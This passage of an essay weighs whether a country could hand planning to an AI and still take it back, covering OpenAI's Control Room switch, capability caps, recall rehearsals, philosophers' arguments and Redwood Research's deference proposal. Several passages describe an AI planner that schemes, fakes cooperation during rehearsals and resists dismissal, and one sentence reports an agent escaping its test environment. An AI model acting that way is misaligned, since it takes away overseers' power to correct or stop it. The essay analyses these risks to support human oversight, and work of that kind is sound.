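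Developers therefore also want a switch that works whether or not the model cooperates. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes one such system, which tracks the jobs that models run across the company's research computers and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how. Monitoring software sends Control Room the number of a job that has to stop. The next time that job requests output from the model, the computers find that it no longer has permission and refuse. This can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to expire. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse all such requests until it is working again.

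That is a sensible default for research, where a stopped experiment does little harm. It would be a bad one for a planner that runs the electricity grid, since a fault in the switch could black out the country. Control Room covers OpenAI's research and not its public services, which the company can shut down by other means. Halting the model is also only the first step in a recall. The planner might stop within thirty-five seconds of parliament's vote, but someone would still have to set the hospitals' budgets.

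Companies hold both of these powers. Claude's constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say when those who direct Claude disagree about safety. OpenAI's staff operate Control Room. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's assurance that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", but those people are OpenAI's employees. A parliament that licensed its planner from such a company could cancel the contract, but it would need the company's help to stop the model itself, unless it had its own copy and its own off switch.

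### OpenAI's proposal to limit the gap

An AI that accepts being stopped could still be so far ahead of people that they wouldn't know when to stop it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on that gap. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present AI's potential to empower people as a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their concern that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond our understanding.

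The proposal's first principle is that AI companies should agree on limits to how much smarter than people superintelligence can become, and loosen them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each threshold of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words.

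Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first limit in OpenAI's proposal is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh for a proposal meant as a starting point, though a limit that can move and has no enforcer depends heavily on the companies' good will. OpenAI argues that the rules have to be shared because caution puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment,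 and says it did so "at a real competitive cost".

In the recall model, part of what people lose by taking planning back is the difference in quality between the AI's plans and their own. A cap on the gap in intelligence would limit that loss and make drift easier to notice. It would do little about lost skills, missing data or closed ministries, so a planner no cleverer than a good civil servant could still become almost impossible to dismiss after thirty years. Perplexity measures a model's ability, so it wouldn't show how much a country depends on the model.

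### May a people vote for AI rule that nobody can end?

So far this section has assumed that people want to keep the power of recall. But the ten million might vote to give it up in a fair referendum, with full information, perhaps to protect a good planner from a future demagogue.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered a similar choice, selling oneself into slavery. He thought society should let adults make their own decisions, including foolish ones, but should not enforce a contract of this kind. We leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty. A man who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, so respect for it is no reason to uphold the sale.

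The argument also applies fairly well to the referendum. Citizens who lose a vote normally accept the result because they think the people should govern themselves. That reason can't support a result that would stop the people from ever governing themselves again.

Defenders of a permanent mandate can answer that life under a kind AI planner isn't slavery, because people could still speak, marry and travel as they liked and would give up only their political liberty. Mill accepted that ordinary life constantly requires us to agree to limits on our freedom. The philosopher Robert Nozick went further in 1974 and wrote that a free society would let a person sell himself into slavery. But that person would bind only himself. If 60 percent of the ten million voted for permanent AI rule, they would also bind the other 40 percent, who hadn't agreed to it. So even someone who rejects Mill's view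 of slavery contracts has reason to reject this vote.

But nations already limit their own future choices. Changing the American Constitution normally takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Germany's constitution goes further and forbids any amendment that affects human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. A supporter of AI rule might see a permanent mandate as another such rule.

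However, the German clause protects people's power to decide, whereas a permanent planner would end it. The constitution also allows the German people to replace it with one they freely adopt. The judges who interpret the clause serve limited terms, and later parliaments choose their successors, while a permanent planner would go on interpreting its own mandate. When East Germany's parliament voted in 1990 to join West Germany, it ended its own state with no provision for leaving again, but its citizens kept a vote in the larger country.

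The comparison works better for narrow guardians such as Plan A's, which would only keep anyone attempting a coup from controlling nuclear weapons. Like the German clause, such a guardian would be meant to protect self-rule, which a coup would end. But citizens could not correct a guardian that mistook a lawful change of government for a coup.

Later generations can also complain that they never voted. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. People live longer now. If everyone in the country of ten million lived to 80 and could vote from 18, and ages were evenly spread, half the voters would be new after 31 years and all would be new after 62.

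Madison replied that the living also owe something to the dead, who may have taken on debts for their descendants' benefit, and that laws which kept expiring would leave property insecure. He was right that no generation can start from nothing, since we all inherit roads, borders and constitutions we did not choose. But people can usually change what they inherit, even if it is hard, and a permanent mandate would remove that possibility. Refusing to hand over power also affects later generations, who might have lived better under the planner, but they can normally reconsider that decision.

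A legal right to recall doesn't fully answer the complaint. If voters in 2070 could end the mandate only by giving up 40 percent of their income, they would be almost as stuck as under a permanent one. That cost would have built up gradually, without voters ever approving it in a referendum.

### Keeping recall affordable

Mill mentions with interest the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal service should bind people only for a limited time. An AI's mandate to plan could similarly expire after, say, four years unless parliament renewed it, so the mandate would end if parliament did nothing. Britain has used a version of this rule to control its army since 1689. The army's legal basis lapses unless parliament regularly renews it.

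Renewing the mandate can become a habit. American law makes national emergencies expire after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents kept extending the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. An expiry date also doesn't lower the cost of taking planning back. If resuming human planning would cost 11 percent of national income, parliament will renew the mandate even if it has a very low opinion of the planner. Letting parts of the mandate expire in different years, with housing first and energy the year after, would help because parliament could take back one area without taking back everything.

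Reserve staff would lower the cost of recall. Suppose the country spends 0.3 percent of national income a year, or 1.2 billion, on 8,000 people who can plan without the AI, along with their own data and training, and this keeps the cost of recall from ever rising above 3 percent. In the model, a planner that drifted as far as it could each year would cost people 65 percent of one year's income over the first ten years without the reserve, and 29 percent with it. The reserve would therefore save 36 percent of a year's income and cost 3 percent over the decade, so on these figures it is worth having if the chance of such drift is more than one in twelve. It would save less if the planner drifted less. The calculation leaves out the value of being in control, which is the main reason to want a reserve.

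The reserve staff would need to do some of the planning themselves, since people who only read the AI planner's reports would soon be unable to replace it. The staff could plan housing for one region in ten, with the regions chosen by lottery and changed every few years. This would keep them in practice and give the country independent figures to compare with the AI's. Residents of those regions might get worse plans than everyone else, so the rest of the country should probably compensate them. For jobs no human can do fast enough, such as balancing the electricity grid, the reserve would have to include simpler software that engineers fully understood.

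Bank regulation offers a precedent for preparing to do without something that seems indispensable. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators required the largest banks to write "living wills", plans for how they could fail without bringing down the economy. In 2016 the regulators rejected five of the biggest banks' plans as not credible. Parliament could require a similar plan for ending the AI planner's mandate, and an audit office could reject it if it wasn't credible.

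A rehearsal would test the recall plan better than having an auditor read it. Once a year, on a date that neither the ministry nor the planner knew in advance, officials would run one policy area without the AI for a month. They might discover that nobody has the password to the land register, or that a hospital's software accepts orders only from the planner. This would give them a rough measure of how hard it would be to take planning back, which they could otherwise only guess. A month is too short to show how good human plans would be over ten years. Nor would the rehearsal prove that the AI would accept a real dismissal, because a planner that recognised a rehearsal could cooperate in it and resist later.

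Kulveit and colleagues' warning about expensive safeguards applies to all of this. In a bad year, the finance minister would be tempted to cut 8,000 people whose work software does better. To make such cuts harder, the audit office could publish its estimate of the cost of recall after each rehearsal, and the law could bar parliament from giving the planner new tasks while the estimate was above 3 percent. Parliament could still repeal the law, but its members would have to vote in public to make the planner harder to dismiss.

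## Would better results justify giving up self-rule?

Members of parliament who voted to make the AI planner harder to dismiss might have a good reason. Suppose that in ten years it has halved the housing queue and cut childhood asthma by a third, and no elected government ever did as well. Its supporters could then ask why the country spends 1.2 billion a year to keep the option of returning to a worse system.

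### The state as a service

Alexander argues that the state is a service provider, and that people may automate services. When traffic lights replaced police officers at crossroads, nobody thought the city had become less free. On this view, replacing ministers with an AI that runs courts and hospitals better is the same kind of improvement on a larger scale.

The philosopher Joseph Raz developed a related idea, the service conception of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought that someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you would act more in line with the reasons you already have by following their directives than by following your own judgment. For example, a patient has reason to take enough of a drug to cure her but not enough to poison her. If a drug regulator's dose limit gets her closer to the right amount than her own guess would, the regulator has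 authority over her on that question.

Raz also thought that an authority's directive should replace your own weighing of the reasons. Suppose the AI planner gets 90 of every 100 housing decisions right, and citizens overrule it in the 12 cases where they feel surest that it is wrong. If it is wrong in four of those and they correct all four, they also spoil eight good decisions, leaving 86 right, fewer than if they had always followed the planner.

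But Raz's theory supports much less than a general mandate, because it tests authority separately for each person and subject. He thought the government might not have authority over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety, or over someone who had always lived beside a river on how to look after it. The neighbour who knows that a field floods every March is in a similar position. An AI planner could have authority over her on the electricity grid but not on where homes should go.

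Raz later spelled out a further condition, that getting the right answer has to matter more than deciding for yourself. Most people let a doctor choose their antibiotic but wouldn't let her choose their husband, even if she were likely to choose well. Alexander's argument works if choosing a country's goals is like choosing an antibiotic, but self-government matters to people largely because they think choosing some of those goals is more like choosing whom to marry.

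The comparison with a service also assumes a customer who knows what she wants, but the farmer did not ask for anything. The state mostly decides between people who want different things, so helping the families in damp flats means doing less for the cancer patients.

### Does knowing better make you the boss?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying the better ones. But he denies that this entitles those people to rule. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist, for example, may know what her neighbour should eat, but she can't order him to eat it.

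He holds that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so nobody's wisdom can justify that power. An AI planner might avoid part of this objection. If it had predicted rents correctly for twenty years, nobody could reasonably deny that it was good at predicting them. But a Catholic and an atheist who both admired its forecasts could still disagree about whether its views on euthanasia were wise, and no forecasting record would settle that disagreement.

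One of Estlund's own examples could support handover. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured. Estlund thinks she has authority over him even if he never agreed to obey, because it would be wrong of him to refuse. If the AI planner could save thousands of children, perhaps it would also be wrong of the ten million to refuse it. I think the example supports less than that, since the passenger can see the injured people and the attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive. It would more easily justify letting an AI run the response to an epidemic for a month than letting it run the country.

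### Handing over to an AI that changes its mind

Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote the June 2026 essay on morally reflective AIs as a visiting scholar at the research nonprofit Forethought, hopes they will do much more than shorten housing queues. Bentham's Bulldog argues that developers can train an AI to be good, whereas evolution did not select people for goodness, and that AI systems could become far more intelligent than people and fast enough to keep up with a technological explosion. Bentham's Bulldog adds that nearly every past society tolerated something monstrous, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first that didn't.

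By the essay's rough estimates, a future that follows a sensible compromise between moral theories might have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible one. A future without such guidance, which the blogger expects if people stay in charge, might have less than a tenth of that. These numbers are guesses, but they explain why someone might consider giving up a vote in parliament a small loss.

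The blogger would hand over most decisions only to AI systems that met six conditions:

- **Alignment.** There is strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming, either from how they behave when they could get away with misbehaving or from research into their internal workings.
- **Philosophical skill.** They care about finding moral truths and sometimes reach views that no human holds. Professional philosophers could judge whether they are better than the best people in the field.
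- **No lock-in.** They stay willing to revise their values.
- **Coherence.** Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which is not yet true of current models.
- **Intelligence.** They are immensely more capable than people.
- **Testing.** They have already done well at something smaller, such as running a company, and people have spent a period making big decisions mostly in consultation with them.

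The second condition would be very hard to check. If an AI reached a moral view that no philosopher shared, its examiners would have to decide whether it had discovered something or argued brilliantly for a mistake. They could check a mathematical proof by computer, but ethics has no equivalent test. Once people had some assurance that the AI was good at philosophy, the blogger would ask it whether its values were objectively right, but trust in its answer would depend on that earlier assurance.

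The essay's position on reversing the handover is also unstable. Bentham's Bulldog opposes a human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but would ideally make an early handover reversible through something like a constitutional convention. The blogger also predicts that people would most resist the AI's most important corrections. Suppose the planner moved half the health budget to relieving the suffering of wild animals, a cause the blogger takes seriously. The ten million would probably call a convention within weeks. Either the convention could stop the planner, in which case people would still have a veto where it mattered most, or it couldn't, and the handover would be permanent.

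Bentham's Bulldog replies to the objection that handing power to AI disenfranchises people by noting that voters already hand power to representatives and that we don't let children vote. Bentham's Bulldog also finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only for its results. The most important reply is that most future minds may be digital. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, but warns against taking the number literally. If AI rulers would look after these minds and human rulers would neglect them, billions might benefit for each person who lost a say.

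Representatives face re-election, and children grow up and get the vote, so neither comparison supports a permanent handover. The argument about numbers is more serious, but the essay also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe, where nearly all the resources are. That would protect most of what is at stake, and parliament would still decide what happens to the farmer's field.

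One of the essay's proposals would give digital minds political rights, after which they would gradually outnumber human voters. If such minds have interests, republicans should worry about people dominating them. But a company could perhaps create enough of them over a weekend to outvote the whole country. Any scheme for digital citizenship would therefore need a rule about who may create voters, and existing citizens would have to write it.

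### Following laws you can't make your own

Even if the AI planner's moral views were correct, the political philosopher Cristina Lafont would still object to imposing them on people who weren't convinced. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she criticises proposals to improve policy by having citizens defer blindly to others. Deference is blind when people have to accept whatever others decide and have no control over them. Voters also defer to politicians, but they keep some control over them. Lafont thinks that citizens who defer blindly can no longer see the laws they live under as their own.

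She also doubts that the shortcut would achieve what its supporters expect, since citizens have to carry out much of any policy. If the planner banned a kind of farming that nearly everyone considered harmless, people would hide animals, inspectors would ignore violations and parents would tell their children that the law was absurd. Lafont thinks people's resistance to moral advice shows how much persuading remains to be done, whereas Bentham's Bulldog treats it as a reason to go around them.

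History offers some support to both. When the US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, most Americans disapproved of such marriages, and waiting to persuade them would have left couples facing prosecution for years. Today hardly anyone wants the bans back. But the couple who won the case brought it themselves, the judges published reasons that anyone could dispute, and Americans could have amended the constitution if they had felt strongly enough. Lafont defends courts partly because they let a citizen make the majority reconsider its reasons. An AI planner that nobody could challenge would correct the majority without this public exchange of reasons.

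### Would people do worse with the same power?

Keeping humans in charge of very powerful AI is also risky, because a few of them might use it to rule everyone else. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards the view that an AI dictator would be less bad than a human one. He argues that developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest far more consistently than evolution or upbringing rewards people, and that an AI is less likely to be sadistic or vengeful.

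Davidson compares the kinds of people and AI systems that would seize power, which can be much worse than average. Suppose one powerful person in a hundred is a sadist, and sadists are twenty times as likely as the others to attempt a takeover. Then about one in six of those who attempt it will be sadists.

The same reasoning counts against an AI that seizes power, because its training must have failed in some way. Davidson thinks the failure might mostly affect its willingness to take orders, leaving its other values fairly good. He also warns that developers may train future systems largely on automated tasks that reward getting things done, which could make them less kind than today's chatbots.

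A country deciding whether to hand over power has better options than a human dictator or an AI one. It can keep its parliament and courts and make the AI harder to misuse. For example, it could train the planner to refuse illegal orders, require several officials to approve dangerous ones, or adopt a narrow guardian like Plan A's. Fear of a human takeover is a good reason to let an AI refuse to obey a would-be dictator, but a much weaker reason to let it decide how much farmland to give up.

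Handing over power could also help a would-be dictator, who would only need to control the AI that receives it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests letting a plan take effect only if the leading companies' AI systems all agree on it, with investigators checking for collusion. This would help if one system were secretly loyal to someone, but it would help less with mistakes that all the systems had learned from the same text.

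### Deferring to AI before anyone is sure

Some people who would prefer to keep control think they may not have time to do so. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and choosing a strategy. Redwood sees this as a way to get through a dangerous period. People would still make the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth, and the AI systems would accept correction from a group of humans or an institution that humans ultimately run.

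The strategy is to defer to systems only slightly above the minimum ability the job requires, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme and harder to check. These systems would spend much of their effort making the next generation better aligned and wiser. If the first generation is good enough, each generation should make the situation safer. Redwood Research calls this the "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists, but not about how hard it would be to reach.

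The post estimates a chance of more than 90 percent that the AI systems, given a good start, would manage the risks with perhaps a month's lead over dangerous rivals. Getting that start is the difficult part, because developers would have to test the systems on work that people can check and hope that the results carried over to work that they can't. The post describes great uncertainty about how to estimate the chance of success, and says that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks. Deferring might still make sense as a last resort if too little time was left, even if the AI was probably scheming.

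Redwood Research's plan formally leaves people in charge. *Types of handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. Ministers could sign every order while relying completely on AI work that none of them could check. They could take back control whenever they liked if the AI was honest, but they might discover that their signatures had never mattered if it wasn't.

Teslo and other critics ask how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent before giving it permanent power. A rough calculation shows why permanence matters even to someone who cares only about results. Suppose the planner has a 95 percent chance of being good and adding 10 percent of national income a year for a century, and a 5 percent chance of being bad and costing 50 percent a year. Suppose also that ten years of testing would expose four out of five bad planners without rejecting any good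 ones. The table gives each option's expected gains and losses as percentages of one year's income.

| Option | Expected gain from a good planner | Expected loss from a bad one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent mandate now | 950 | 250 | 700 |
| Ten years of tests, then a permanent mandate | 855 | 45 | 810 |
| Mandate now, with a bad planner dismissed after a year | 950 | 2.5 | 947.5 |

Testing first is better than handing over power at once, even though it gives up ten years of gains. Being able to dismiss the planner is better still. Voters might dismiss a good planner by mistake, but on these figures such mistakes would have to destroy about a quarter of its benefits before a permanent mandate did as well.

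The third row, the revocable mandate, is the weak point because a scheming planner might not let anyone dismiss it. People would then face the first row's risks while believing they faced the third's. So the comparison favours a revocable mandate only for systems that people can actually stop, which is another reason to use the least powerful AI that can do the job.

### Falling behind

Countries may not be able to spend ten years on tests. Redwood Research expects refusing to defer to AI to become less and less competitive, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks selection pressure will probably put AI in charge eventually, whatever people prefer. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz says organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to AI because those that bet on it have done so well.

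How much this matters depends on what a country would lose by falling behind. Suppose the ten million keep making their own decisions and their economy grows by 3 percent a year, while an equally rich neighbour lets an AI planner run everything and grows by 5 percent. After twenty years the neighbour's economy will be 47 percent larger, which could pay for many more hospitals and homes. But Portugal still governs itself even though Germans are roughly 40 percent richer than the Portuguese, after adjusting for prices. A people could reasonably decide to keep self-rule and accept being less rich than their neighbour.

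Falling behind in defence would be harder to accept, because a country that loses a war may also lose its self-rule. This is a good argument for letting AI intercept missiles, and perhaps for much more military automation than most people would like. It applies to housing only to the extent that housing affects the tax revenue that funds defence.

Handing planning over to AI would not end the competition either. Two AI planners whose countries were rivals would face the same pressure to spend on weapons and research instead of repairing damp flats. They might be better than people at negotiating a way out, but the ten million could get that advantage by using an AI negotiator and letting parliament ratify the treaty.

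The argument also becomes dangerous when everyone accepts it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticizes a related plan that Alexander wants to leave open. Under that plan, the AI companies most concerned about alignment race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is the same as an openly domineering race, because in both cases people accelerate on the grounds that they are the good guys. He prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. He is writing about the race to build AI, not handover, but two countries that each gave up self-rule for fear of the other would also fail his test, because neither would gain a lead.

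### Amodei's refusal

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that neither efficiency nor security could ever justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He compared AI rule to autocracy, which he would oppose even if it made decisions more efficiently. He called government by AI a "terrible idea", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*. Earlier that month, Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

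Amodei was responding to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which had attributed a very different view to him and others. On this view, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people. Supporters argue, for example, that people should drive much less if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers.

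The example also fits Amodei's reply, which distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Everybody agrees that fewer crashes are better, and the passenger still chooses where to go. Amodei welcomes a great deal of automation for tasks, though he would slow it down if it threatened severe job losses or if AI was building its successors without enough human supervision.

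An AI planner makes this distinction hard to apply. Choosing one field out of sixty looks like a task, and so does each of the other 4,999 judgments the planner makes that year, but together they determine how the country lives. Amodei's earlier statements fall on both sides of the distinction. According to Mills, he has said that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy them first, which is the competition argument applied to security. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide less well.

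Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, finds it odd that Amodei defends self-determination while building machines to replace people, since nobody voted for that. This is a fair criticism of the company, but Amodei's argument could be right even if Anthropic doesn't live up to it.

### What would the critics do instead?

Mowshowitz challenges everyone who rejects handover, because he sees no good alternative except not building superintelligence. He thinks the other proposals are either worse or so unstable that they would fall apart. Barak's proposal, for example, relies on aligned AI systems staying ahead of misaligned ones and keeping them too weak to endanger the world. Barak himself thinks people would quickly lose control on the current path. The Harvard Crimson reports a similar complaint from Ball, who says his industry lacks "a positive vision for our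 institutional future".

The critics can question how stable an arrangement has to be. Every democracy needs upkeep, and many have survived for a century or more through constant repairs. Mowshowitz could reply that those countries had time to recover from their mistakes, whereas a country might not recover from losing control of a superintelligence even once. That is probably right for the most capable systems, so a country can't rely on oversight, tribunals and an annual rehearsal alone to keep control of them.

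However, the lack of a stable alternative would not make handover legitimate. If people can keep self-rule only by not building superintelligence, that is a reason not to build it. A ban on building it would be unstable without inspections and an agreement between the leading powers, and nobody knows whether those powers could keep such an agreement for decades. Some of the people building AI might welcome a ban. Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that some in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

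### Facts and values

Some of these disputes would end if people knew more, and others wouldn't.

| Question | Is it about facts or values? | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Would an AI planner meet agreed goals better than a government? | Facts | Trials in some regions and not in others |
| Could people detect bad motives before the AI was too powerful to stop? | Facts | Tests on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden goals |
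| How much would a self-governing country lose to its rivals? | Facts | Comparing countries as they automate at different speeds |
| Can digital minds suffer? | Partly facts | Research on consciousness, though it may never be conclusive |
| Whose idea of "fairly" should the planner follow? | Values | Argument, and then a vote |
| Is self-rule worth having for its own sake? | Values | Argument alone |

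We can find out what someone really disagrees about by assuming that every factual question is settled in the AI's favor: the planner is certainly good, its plans are better than any parliament's, and every rival country has already handed planning over to AI. Estlund and Lafont would still object, and it seems Amodei would too, at least about government, but Bentham's Bulldog would have no objection left.

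If AI planning would not bring better results, most of the disagreement disappears. Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over control to an AI that might be scheming unless the alternative was worse, and says today's models are too incoherent for the job anyway. So for now, someone who values self-rule only for its results can have almost as much reason to keep it as someone who thinks no results could justify giving it up.
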